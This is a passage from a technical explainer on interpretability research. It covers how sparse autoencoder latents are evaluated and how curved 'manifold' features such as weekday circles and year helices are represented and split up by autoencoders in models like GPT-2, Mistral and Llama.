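The score may be a poor guide to the quality of an autoencoder's design, as well as to steering. Karvonen and colleagues remark that automated scores often do not clearly separate good designs from bad ones, and two comparisons with standard autoencoders gave very different results.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions. Standard training instead rewards accurate reconstruction of the whole activation, including parts that hardly affect those predictions. In end-to-end training, the reconstruction replaces the original activation, the model runs its remaining layers, and the loss measures how much its predictions change. The model could reach the same predictions through different computations in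 those layers, so one version also penalises changes to their activations. Braun and colleagues used simulation to compare the interpretability of this version with that of standard autoencoders in three layers of GPT-2 small, testing about 200 latents from each autoencoder.

The table shows the average score of the end-to-end autoencoders minus that of the standard ones, for two comparisons. One matches autoencoders with similar numbers of active latents. The other matches those that increase the model's prediction loss by similar amounts when their reconstructions replace the activations.

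| Autoencoders matched on | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Only the differences of 0.08 and 0.10 were statistically significant. Autoencoders with similar numbers of active latents scored about the same, although they differed greatly in how well they preserved the model's predictions. In layer 2, the standard autoencoder raised the loss by 0.101 and the end-to-end one by 0.039. This improvement was the main purpose of the new design, but the score did not reflect it. The confidence intervals extended about 0.06 either side, so the comparison could also have missed small differences in interpretability.

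At similar losses, the end-to-end autoencoders had only about half as many active latents as the standard ones, for example 37 against 69 in layer 6, so their higher scores may come from being sparser. But the end-to-end autoencoder in layer 10 was also much sparser than the standard one, and its score was hardly different.

Braun and colleagues also found latents that had little to do with the model's predictions. In layer 10, one region of a map of decoder directions contained 593 standard latents but only 2 end-to-end ones. All of these latents pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most. When they replaced the activation's component along that direction with its value from other text, the model's predictions barely changed, as long as they left the first token alone. Some of the latents were still interpretable. A standard autoencoder can therefore score well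 partly through latents that describe variation the model hardly uses.

The second comparison found a large difference in scores. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard single-layer encoder can't always recover the correct sparse code, even where recovery is possible in principle. They compared it with a multilayer encoder, which adds a hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which has no encoder and instead searches for the best code for each activation. They trained all three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents each, and scored 500 latents per method with a form of detection. The median F1 was 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and about 0.6 for the other two.

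This gap is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear, and O'Neill and colleagues call for further investigation. They wrote and tested explanations using only the strongest activations, so the multilayer latents could be easier to explain only when they are strongly active. The standard latents also did surprisingly badly. The typical one scored below 0.67, the F1 that a judge gets by always answering "active" when half of the test examples are active, as seems to have been roughly the case here.

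A higher score also doesn't show that the multilayer encoder is more faithful to the model. An encoder with an extra layer could combine several pieces of information into a concept that the network never computes, and a judge would find such a latent as easy to predict as one that matches a real feature. Researchers use simple encoders partly because of this worry, but O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction too strict, because the activations already result from many layers of computation. Intervening on the latents would be a better way to settle the disagreement than comparing interpretability scores.

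O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding recovered the true codes in synthetic data better than the other methods they tested, but on GPT-2 its latents scored no higher for interpretability than those of a standard sparse autoencoder. They think they probably had not trained sparse coding well enough at that scale, so the result is weak evidence that better recovery does not improve the score.

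### Other measures of usefulness

Steering is only one possible use. The other tests in *SAEBench* cover several more:

- Sparse probing measures how well a single latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept such as sentiment.
- Unlearning measures whether suppressing some latents removes the model's knowledge of a subject, such as dangerous biology, while leaving other knowledge intact.
- RAVEL measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing related ones. For example, the model should come to place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.
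- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when it should identify a profession, and measures whether removing a few latents corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves the detection of other concepts unharmed.

The remaining tests measure absorption, reconstruction and interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues found that improvements on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly less well than other designs, but at typical sparsity levels they did best on five of the eight tests, including sparse probing and RAVEL. Their advantage grew with the number of latents. Sparsity strongly affects many of the results, so Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs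 at several levels of sparsity. Other methods still outperformed autoencoders on several of the tasks.

### The trade-off between compression, accuracy and mixed meaning

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect one autoencoder to be best at everything. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe an autoencoder by three quantities, all of which should be low. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, and the distortion $D$ is the reconstruction error. The polysemanticity $P$ measures how far the latents are from standing for single concepts. For $m$ latents with directions $d_i$, and true concepts with directions $v_\ell$,

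$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

A latent that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to the sum, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts adds 0.5.

Requiring a low $P$ rules out some autoencoders, so by definition the best of those that remain can't be better on rate and distortion than the best overall. The theory is more informative about how much worse it is, which depends on how often concepts occur together.

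Suppose an activation contains two concepts, thunder and lightning, as perpendicular directions of strength 1. Two latents that each represent one concept reconstruct it with $R = 2$ and $D = 0$. If only one of them is active, $R = 1$ and $D = 1$, so $R + D$ is 2 in both cases. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, $R + D$ for single-concept latents always equals the average number of concepts present, so lowering one term raises the other by the same amount. A merged latent for "thunder and lightning" reconstructs the same activation with $R = 1$ and $D = 0$, which lowers the total to 1.

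Suppose an autoencoder has too few latents, with one for thunder but none for lightning. If it merges the two by adding lightning to the thunder latent's decoder direction, the error falls by 1 each time they occur together and rises by 1 each time thunder occurs without lightning. Merging therefore reduces the total error if thunder comes with lightning more than half the time. The benefit depends on how often the concepts occur together, and Mencattini and colleagues give a case in which merging reduces the error even though the two concepts are uncorrelated. They conclude that polysemantic latents result from the training data, and that a new architecture can't remove them without making the autoencoder less sparse or less accurate.

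These exact results assume that concepts are either present or absent, that their directions are perpendicular, and that each latent is a sum of whole concepts. Real activations need not meet any of these conditions. But the trade-off also appeared in a simulation with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions can't all be perpendicular.

Mencattini and colleagues then used the trade-off to check the *SAEBench* measures on existing autoencoders for Gemma. They compared pairs in which one autoencoder was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. They expected this better compressor to mix meanings more, and so to score worse on any measure that tracks single meanings. The table shows how often it scored better instead in pairs of TopK autoencoders.

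| Measure | Pairs in which the better compressor did better |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% |
| Unlearning | 76% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | about half |
| Absorption | about half |
| Feature splitting | 44% |
| Sparse probing | 35% |

The interpretability score contradicted the prediction most strongly, and Mencattini and colleagues suggest that it may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity. But their theory describes the best result possible at each rate and distortion, not how any two trained autoencoders must compare. A larger autoencoder could be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic than a smaller one. Many of the pairs probably do differ in size, because when two autoencoders are the same size, the one that uses more latents per token normally reconstructs better, so neither is both sparser and more accurate. The 89% may therefore largely reflect the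 rise in interpretability scores with autoencoder size that Karvonen and colleagues had already found.

In the table, better compression tended to go with better interpretability and unlearning scores but worse sparse probing. A researcher who wants a single latent that detects a given concept could therefore make a poor choice by picking the autoencoder with the highest interpretability score. The pattern was different among ReLU autoencoders, where better compressors tended to do better on every measure except feature splitting.

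## What a manifold feature is

The values of a manifold feature lie on a low-dimensional, usually curved shape that spans several directions, and the position on the shape gives the value. Mencattini and colleagues measured polysemanticity by comparing each latent's direction with the directions of single concepts. This assumes that every concept has a single direction, which is not true of manifold features.

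We can describe the size of such a shape with two numbers. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The dimension of its containing subspace is the number of perpendicular directions needed to hold the whole shape. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but the smallest subspace that contains it is a plane, which has two dimensions. The two numbers differ because the circle is curved.

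| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Dimension of containing subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Flat disc | 2 | 2 |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 |

A single-direction feature corresponds to the first row. The gap between the two numbers has no fixed limit, since a curve with an intrinsic dimension of one could bend through ten or more directions.

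### The weekday circle

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. If $k$ is 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on up to 6 for Sunday, the position of each day is

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

The distance between two days then depends only on how far apart they are in the week. It is 0.87 for adjacent days, 1.56 for days two apart and 1.95 for days three apart. Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. Counting forward is a rotation, so moving two days forward from Saturday gives Monday without a special rule for the end of the week.

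No single direction puts the days in order. Measured along a direction at angle $\varphi$, day $k$ has the value $\cos(2\pi k/7 - \varphi)$. If the direction points at Monday, Monday has the value 1, Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both have −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both have −0.90. Turning the direction slightly towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but gives the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Along any direction, the value rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so at most four consecutive days can be in the right order.

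A single direction can still pick out one day. Along the direction of Wednesday, no other day has a value above 0.62, so a latent with a threshold of 0.8 would be active only on Wednesday. Seven such latents could cover the whole circle, but none of their explanations would include the order of the days.

### One feature or two

We can plot any two single-direction features against each other, so finding a pattern in a plane doesn't prove that it is one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition to separate the two cases. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift these numbers so that they split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions:

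- The feature is separable, which means that $a$ and $b$ are independent: $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The feature is a mixture, which means that $b$ is zero for some share $w$ of the inputs: $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$. Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, and the two terms do not overlap.

A feature is irreducible if it is neither separable nor a mixture. Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as a separable pair, because they vary more or less independently. Dog breed might be a mixture, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. They are not separable, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and they are not a mixture, because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points and so can't contain a noticeable share of them.

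Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line (or, in higher dimensions, a flat surface):

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

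They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. A feature is more likely to be irreducible if $S$ is high and $M_\epsilon$ is low.

For seven equally common days, the mixture index depends heavily on how the days are arranged. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, six of the seven would have the value zero along Monday's direction, and the index would be 86%. If the days lie on a circle, the best band contains only two of them, and the index is 29%. Taken literally, the original definition would count even the circle as a mixture, because a line through any two of its seven points holds two sevenths of the data. Irreducibility is therefore a matter of degree for a concept with only a few values. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree may be subjective, and that their definition covers only how the values are distributed, not what the network does with them.

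To search for such features, they grouped about 25,000 latents of a GPT-2 small autoencoder into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions, then reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. Three clusters showed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They ranked all the clusters by a combination of the two indices, and these three came 9th, 28th and 15th. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, but nothing else as clear in the roughly 2,000 clusters they inspected by hand. Such features may be rare, but it is also possible that most have more than two dimensions, that the clustering missed them, or that nobody recognised what they meant.

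### Activations as sums of points

A network would have to store manifold features alongside everything else in the same activation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe this with a model called the additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept $i$ has a shape $\mathcal{M}_i$, and an activation is the sum of one point from each shape that is active:

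$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

$S$ is the set of active shapes, a small fraction of the total, and $f_i$ places a point of the shape in activation space. For example, at the end of "It was freezing on Wednesday", the activation might be the sum of a point on the weekday circle, a point on a temperature curve, and contributions from whatever else is active.

If a shape is a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin, each of its points is some amount of one fixed direction. If all the shapes are rays, the sum becomes the one in the linear representation hypothesis. Single-direction features are a special case of this model, and one activation can contain both single-direction and manifold features. In the model, a network still adds its features together, but a feature can have more than one dimension. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a precise case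 in which to study autoencoders, and do not claim that real networks fit it.

Manifold features can also be in superposition. If the subspaces containing them have more dimensions in total than the activation, they must overlap. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces that fit into a space still grows exponentially with the space's dimension. The exponent in their lower bound is inversely proportional to the square of the subspaces' dimension, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for lines. If the true maximum is close to this bound, far fewer planes fit than lines, and training should favour features with as few dimensions as possible.

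A manifold feature can carry a value as well as show that a concept is present. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that the cosine similarity between two activations may encode the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold. On the weekday circle, for example, two days $j$ steps apart have a cosine similarity of $\cos(2\pi j/7)$, which gives the angle between them and therefore the length of the shorter arc. Such an encoding would explain why distances between activations often match people's judgments of how closely related two values are.

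### Shapes in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differ mainly in one value, then applied PCA to the last token's activations in layer 19 to look for shapes. The table shows five of their nine concepts.

| Concept | What varied in the sentence | Examples | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Time and day of the week | 420 | Circle |
| Year | The year in a date | 199 | Helix |
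| Colour | The hex code of a colour | About 900 | Paraboloid |
| Age | A person's age in years | 99 | Line |
| Temperature | Degrees Fahrenheit outside | 150 | Line |

A paraboloid is a bowl-shaped surface. In this one, hue runs around the bowl and lightness is the other coordinate. Age and temperature are less clearly manifold features in the sense used here. Each lies along a line, and one direction is enough to represent it unless the line bends.

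Plots like these show how the model arranges the values when almost nothing else changes. Most of the variation in these sentences comes from the concept being studied, so PCA was likely to pick it out. The plots don't show whether the shape stands out in ordinary text or affects what the model does.

### Moving along the shape

Bhalla and colleagues used steering to test the effect on the output. They divided each concept's values into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the activations in each bin, keeping only the principal components that explained 90% of the variance. They then moved the activation in a straight line from each average to the next, in 5 to 10 steps, and recorded the probabilities of certain next tokens. For temperature, the model had to continue a sentence about the weather after ", which is", and they tracked tokens ranging from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning".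 The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path.

This shows that the part of the activation containing the shape influences the output, and that points between the averages produce sensible intermediate answers. It is weaker evidence that the curve itself matters. The path passes through the averages in order, so the answers should also come in order if the intervention works at all. If Wednesday and Thursday were two separate single-direction features, moving from Wednesday to Thursday would also smoothly lower the probability of Wednesday and raise that of Thursday.

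A straight path between neighbouring days also stays close to the circle. The midpoint between Wednesday and Thursday is at 0.90 of the radius. The midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday would be much closer to the centre, at 0.22 of the radius, where there is no day. Comparing that path with one that goes around the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday would be a stronger test of whether the model depends on the curve.

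Engels and colleagues earlier tested the weekday circle with arithmetic. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is", for all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right, although it has circles for both concepts. A model can therefore have the shape but be unable to use it for this task.

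To test whether the two larger models used the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation of the day's token to the ideal circle. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a question about the other day.

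That is good evidence that the plane holds most of the information about the day that the model needs. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the differences between the seven days would fill six dimensions. A plane could hold only part of those differences, so the effect should have been weaker. In a further test on Mistral, the researchers moved the activation to positions at many angles and distances from the centre. The angle largely determined which day the model output.

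### Nothing between the days

A few points can lie on many different curves. In the clusters from GPT-2, the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, and the months sat at the corners of a dodecagon. We can draw a circle through the seven days, but it adds no information unless the positions between them also mean something.

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the activations in the plane of the weekdays. The very early version of each day was closer to the previous day, and the very late version was closer to the next. Their clusters for Mistral also had a region for the weekend between Saturday and Sunday, and one for winter between December and January. The positions between days and between months therefore seem to have a meaning, at least in this model. But the evidence consists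 of plots, and Engels and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these positions.

### Shapes with graded strength

So far each day has had one fixed point, but a text may be more or less strongly about Wednesday. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues found, the principal component with the most variation was not part of the circle. It measured intensity, and the circle was larger where the intensity was higher. They suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. With strength $s$ and angle $\theta$, a simple version is

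$$(s,\ s\cos\theta,\ s\sin\theta)$$

This cone has an intrinsic dimension of two but needs three directions to represent it. If we fix the angle at Wednesday and vary only the strength, we get a ray from the tip of the cone, which is what a single-direction feature looks like. So the same data could be described as one cone or as seven rays that happen to be arranged in a ring. The two descriptions differ in what they imply about the space between the rays and why the rays are in that order.

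### Circles from correlated single directions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that single directions can form a ring even when no feature represents position around it. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text. They then trained a small autoencoder to compress these 10,000 yes-or-no values into far fewer numbers and recover them. Each word had only one direction, $w_i$, yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

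The cause is that related words occur together. January appears more often with February and December than with August. The autoencoder recovers the value $f_i$ of word $i$ as

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. Elhage and colleagues treated interference mainly as noise that a network has to keep small, which describes it well when features are unrelated. But interference can help when words tend to occur together. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of one is evidence for the other. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", the autoencoder recovered the word better when the surrounding words were present than when it was alone.

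Sharing directions in this way also keeps the weights small. If $d$ features each have a separate direction of length 1, the squared lengths add up to $d$. In a solution that uses the main correlations in a space of $m$ dimensions, the total is only about $m$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore encourages sharing. Strong compression does too. In a synthetic example with 12 features and cyclic correlations, the circle appeared when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were all perpendicular.

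The months in the Wikipedia experiment were still separate features. A linear decoder recovered whether each month was present with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. It could do this because the months' directions were not confined to the plane in which the circle appears. In a plane, two features present at once would be ambiguous. For example, if the days of the week lay on a circle in a plane, adding the positions of Monday and Thursday would give a point halfway between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday, at only 0.45 of the radius.

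The correlation account fits some of the evidence for manifold features surprisingly well. "Very late on Monday" could activate a Monday feature strongly and a Tuesday feature weakly, and the sum would lie between the two days. It would fall inside the circle by at most 10% of the radius, which would be hard to see in noisy data. Text in which two days matter at the same token might distinguish the accounts better, because two single-direction features can both be present, while the additive mixture allows only one point from each shape.

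Prieto and colleagues do not think correlations explain every shape. They distinguish presence-coding features, which show whether something is there, from value-coding features, which carry a number such as a coordinate. To study the second kind, they trained a network to give the relative position of pairs of cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The task covered 1,000 US cities, and each pair appeared only once, so the cities had no useful correlations. A linear map trained on some cities still recovered the coordinates of others from the network's activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. When they kept only the directions for the coordinates and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, even though the replaced directions made up over 90% of the dimensions. When they removed the coordinates instead, accuracy fell to 22%.

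They therefore suggest asking whether a shape reflects which features occur together. If the shape appears without such correlations, as the map of cities did, the network has probably learned the values. The test is harder to apply to weekdays and months in a language model, because these words have cyclic correlations in text but the model may also have to calculate with them. A shape that started as a by-product of correlations could also become useful later. The interventions of Engels and colleagues suggest that Mistral uses its weekday circle, whatever its origin.

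The link between correlations and geometry is mathematically precise for a simple type of model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. A table of co-occurrences with this property has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, the independent patterns from which we can rebuild the table. If the slowest wave is the strongest, the two main coordinates of month $k$ are proportional to

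$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{12}\right)$$

This is a circle. Adding a wave with twice the frequency bends it out of the plane, like the rim of a saddle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to reproduce a sphere that other researchers had found in language models' representations of celestial objects.

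Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle remained, which complicates the sceptical reading. They attribute this to an underlying variable that controls the statistics of many words at once. For months, a natural candidate is the time of year, which also affects how often people write about snow, harvests or holidays. If that explanation is right, the correlations exist because the text reflects a quantity that is itself cyclic. There is then less conflict between saying that the circle comes from correlations and saying that it represents a real value.

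The opposing view, that features are single directions, also has recent support. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that representations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and derive that larger autoencoders should keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer features. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one. Bhalla and colleagues would expect less stability for curved concepts, because many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well.

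These results suggest that many features behave like stable single directions, at least in embedding models. The additive mixture allows for this, because most of its shapes could be rays. The results don't rule out manifold features among the other 30%, or even among the matches, since seven tight groups of points on a circle could produce the same seven latents each time.

Bhalla and colleagues are also cautious about the word "manifold", which they call "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a manifold must look like ordinary flat space up close around every point. They adopt this as a working assumption, but they observe only that activations appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures. Not all of these would meet the definition. A cone fails at its tip, and they describe the model's representation of geography as a hierarchical tree, which fails wherever it branches.

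## How single-direction features divide up a curved concept

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can use only single directions, whatever the shape of the concept. It can still reconstruct a manifold feature accurately, because a sum of a few directions can reach any point in the subspace that contains the curve. But it can divide the curve among its latents in several ways, and some of them make the curve very hard to recognise for someone who reads one latent at a time.

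### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents acts as a set of axes for the whole manifold. If the containing subspace has $k$ dimensions, a group $S$ of at most $k$ latents must reconstruct every point $x_m$ of the manifold to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\|x_m - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_m)\, d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

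For the weekday circle, the group would be two latents whose values are the day's two coordinates, so neither latent would stand for a single day.

In shattering, each latent is active on its own stretch of the manifold, and hardly any two are active together. Seven latents, one for each day, would shatter the weekday circle. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the curve. A text about Wednesday might activate one latent for Wednesday, another for the middle of the week and a third for working days. Bhalla and colleagues call both outcomes tiling and compare the latents to place cells in the brain, which are each active when an animal is in a particular spot.

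They produced all three outcomes with synthetic data. They placed each of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, varying the number active at a time from 3 to 25. The autoencoders with the fewest active latents shattered the shapes, those with somewhat more came closest to capturing them, and those with the most active latents diluted them.

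Capture was best at about four active latents. This is a little odd, because the shapes average 2.6 dimensions, so four shapes need about ten axes. Even the best autoencoder can't have kept a full set of axes active for every shape. The groups of latents for different shapes were easiest to tell apart at 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to what we would expect.

### How many directions a circle needs

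A theorem by Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, helps to explain why the number of active latents matters so much. Suppose a feature lies in a $d$-dimensional subspace, at a distance $t$ from the origin, and that at most $k$ directions can be active at once. (Here $k$ is a limit on activity, not the dimension of the subspace.) Let $N$ be the smallest number of directions that can reconstruct every point of the feature to within $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, then

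$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough to reconstruct the feature with no error at all.

We can calculate how many directions it takes to cover a circle of radius 1 if only one can be active at a time and we allow an error of up to 0.1. The best reconstruction of a point is the nearest point on the direction's line, so the error is the sine of the angle between the point and the direction. An error of 0.1 allows an angle of 5.7 degrees on either side, so each direction covers 11.5 degrees of the circle. The latents of a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so covering all 360 degrees takes 32 directions. If latents could be negative, each direction would also cover the opposite 11.5 degrees, and 16 would be enough.

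If two features can be active at once, two perpendicular directions can represent every point exactly. If feature values can't be negative, we need three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, so that every point lies between two of them.

| Directions active at once | Error allowed | Directions needed | Directions needed if values can't be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 158 | 315 |
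| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The bound grows faster in higher dimensions. For a feature that needs six dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if one direction can be active at a time, but only by 4 if two can.

The theorem assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere of radius $t$ in its subspace. An arc of a circle in a plane meets this condition. The seven weekdays don't if the feature has no values between them, and seven directions could then reconstruct them perfectly with one active at a time. A helix doesn't meet it either, because a curve can't fill a patch of a surface. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a curve that winds through many dimensions, and such a curve may need far fewer directions.

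An autoencoder can also achieve a low loss with a coarse tiling, because the loss depends on the average error, not the largest one. Seven evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time, would explain about 94% of the variance of a continuous circle.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of the limit on synthetic activations that each combined four features of 1 to 16 dimensions. They counted how many of a TopK autoencoder's latents accounted for 90% of its activity within each feature's subspace. With 64 active latents, the autoencoder used about two latents per dimension, so 16-dimensional features took 32. With 32 active latents, four-dimensional features still took 8, but 16-dimensional ones took 647. The theorem predicts an increase, but the explained variance for the 16-dimensional features also fell from 93% to 47%, so the autoencoder was largely failing to represent them rather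 than tiling them finely.

An L1 penalty encourages tiling even when enough latents can be active to avoid it. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature spread evenly over a circle or sphere, and a decoder that already has a full set of perpendicular axes for it. They prove that adding any other direction in the same subspace lowers the loss, as long as the penalty is not too large and the encoder always finds the best code. As with absorption, one latent aimed directly at a point needs less total activation than two that add up to it.

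On a circle of radius 1, the average total value needed for exact reconstruction from $n$ evenly spaced latents is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The penalty is 1.65 with three latents, 1.27 with four, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Each extra latent reduces it, but most of the reduction comes from the first eight. The argument does not apply to TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they have not shown that TopK training must break up a feature.

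### What autoencoders do in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues tested which outcome occurs in a real language model by training autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they had found the circle of days and the helix of years. They used 500 million tokens from the Pile and trained autoencoders of five designs: standard (with an L1 penalty), JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Each autoencoder had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. They analyzed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

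For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance, and reconstructed the concept from the selected latents alone. If an autoencoder had captured a concept, the reconstruction would stop improving once the number of latents reached the dimension of the subspace containing the concept. Averaged over concepts and autoencoders, the reconstruction kept improving well beyond that point. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifold features.

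The standard for capture is slightly too strict, because latents without negative values need three directions, not two, to represent a circle centred on the origin. That would explain a small excess but not a large one. The average is a bigger limitation, because it can't show whether the autoencoders captured some of the concepts and diluted the rest.

For each autoencoder, Bhalla and colleagues took the top ten latents for years and plotted their values against the year, much like the tuning curves neuroscientists plot for nerve cells. The values rose and fell smoothly, and several latents covered the same years. Most of the autoencoders had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that were active on years with the same last digit. The year 1997, for example, would activate one latent for the 1990s and another for years ending in 7. If the helix makes one turn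 per decade, the decade latents could correspond to the position along it and the last-digit latents to the angle around it.

For weekdays, they sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the circle, including points that no text had produced, and coloured each by its most active latent. Different latents were most active in the regions around different days. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, like slices of a cake, while standard ones divided it along straight lines. So part of what looks like the structure of the concept comes from the autoencoder's design.

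Month names provide similar evidence in another model. Dalili and Mahdavi examined an autoencoder that Engels and colleagues had trained on Mistral 7B. They found 77 latents that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. The 12 latents that contributed most to the circle of months accounted for only 28% of the group's activity on month names. Some of the 77 may respond to something that often accompanies a month, such as a date, but an autoencoder that had captured or neatly shattered the circle would need far fewer.

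Bhalla and colleagues also compared different autoencoders. The autoencoders' decoder directions matched poorly, and so did their latents' activity on random text. But on the points of a single manifold, the patterns of activity matched well. This suggests that different autoencoders preserve the same shape but divide it up differently. If so, a latent that doesn't reappear in a second autoencoder could still reflect something real.

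### Whether curved concepts use up latents

If an autoencoder keeps dividing common curves more finely, it may have few latents left for rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and its loss with $n_i$ latents is $L_i(n_i)$, training should minimise

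$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

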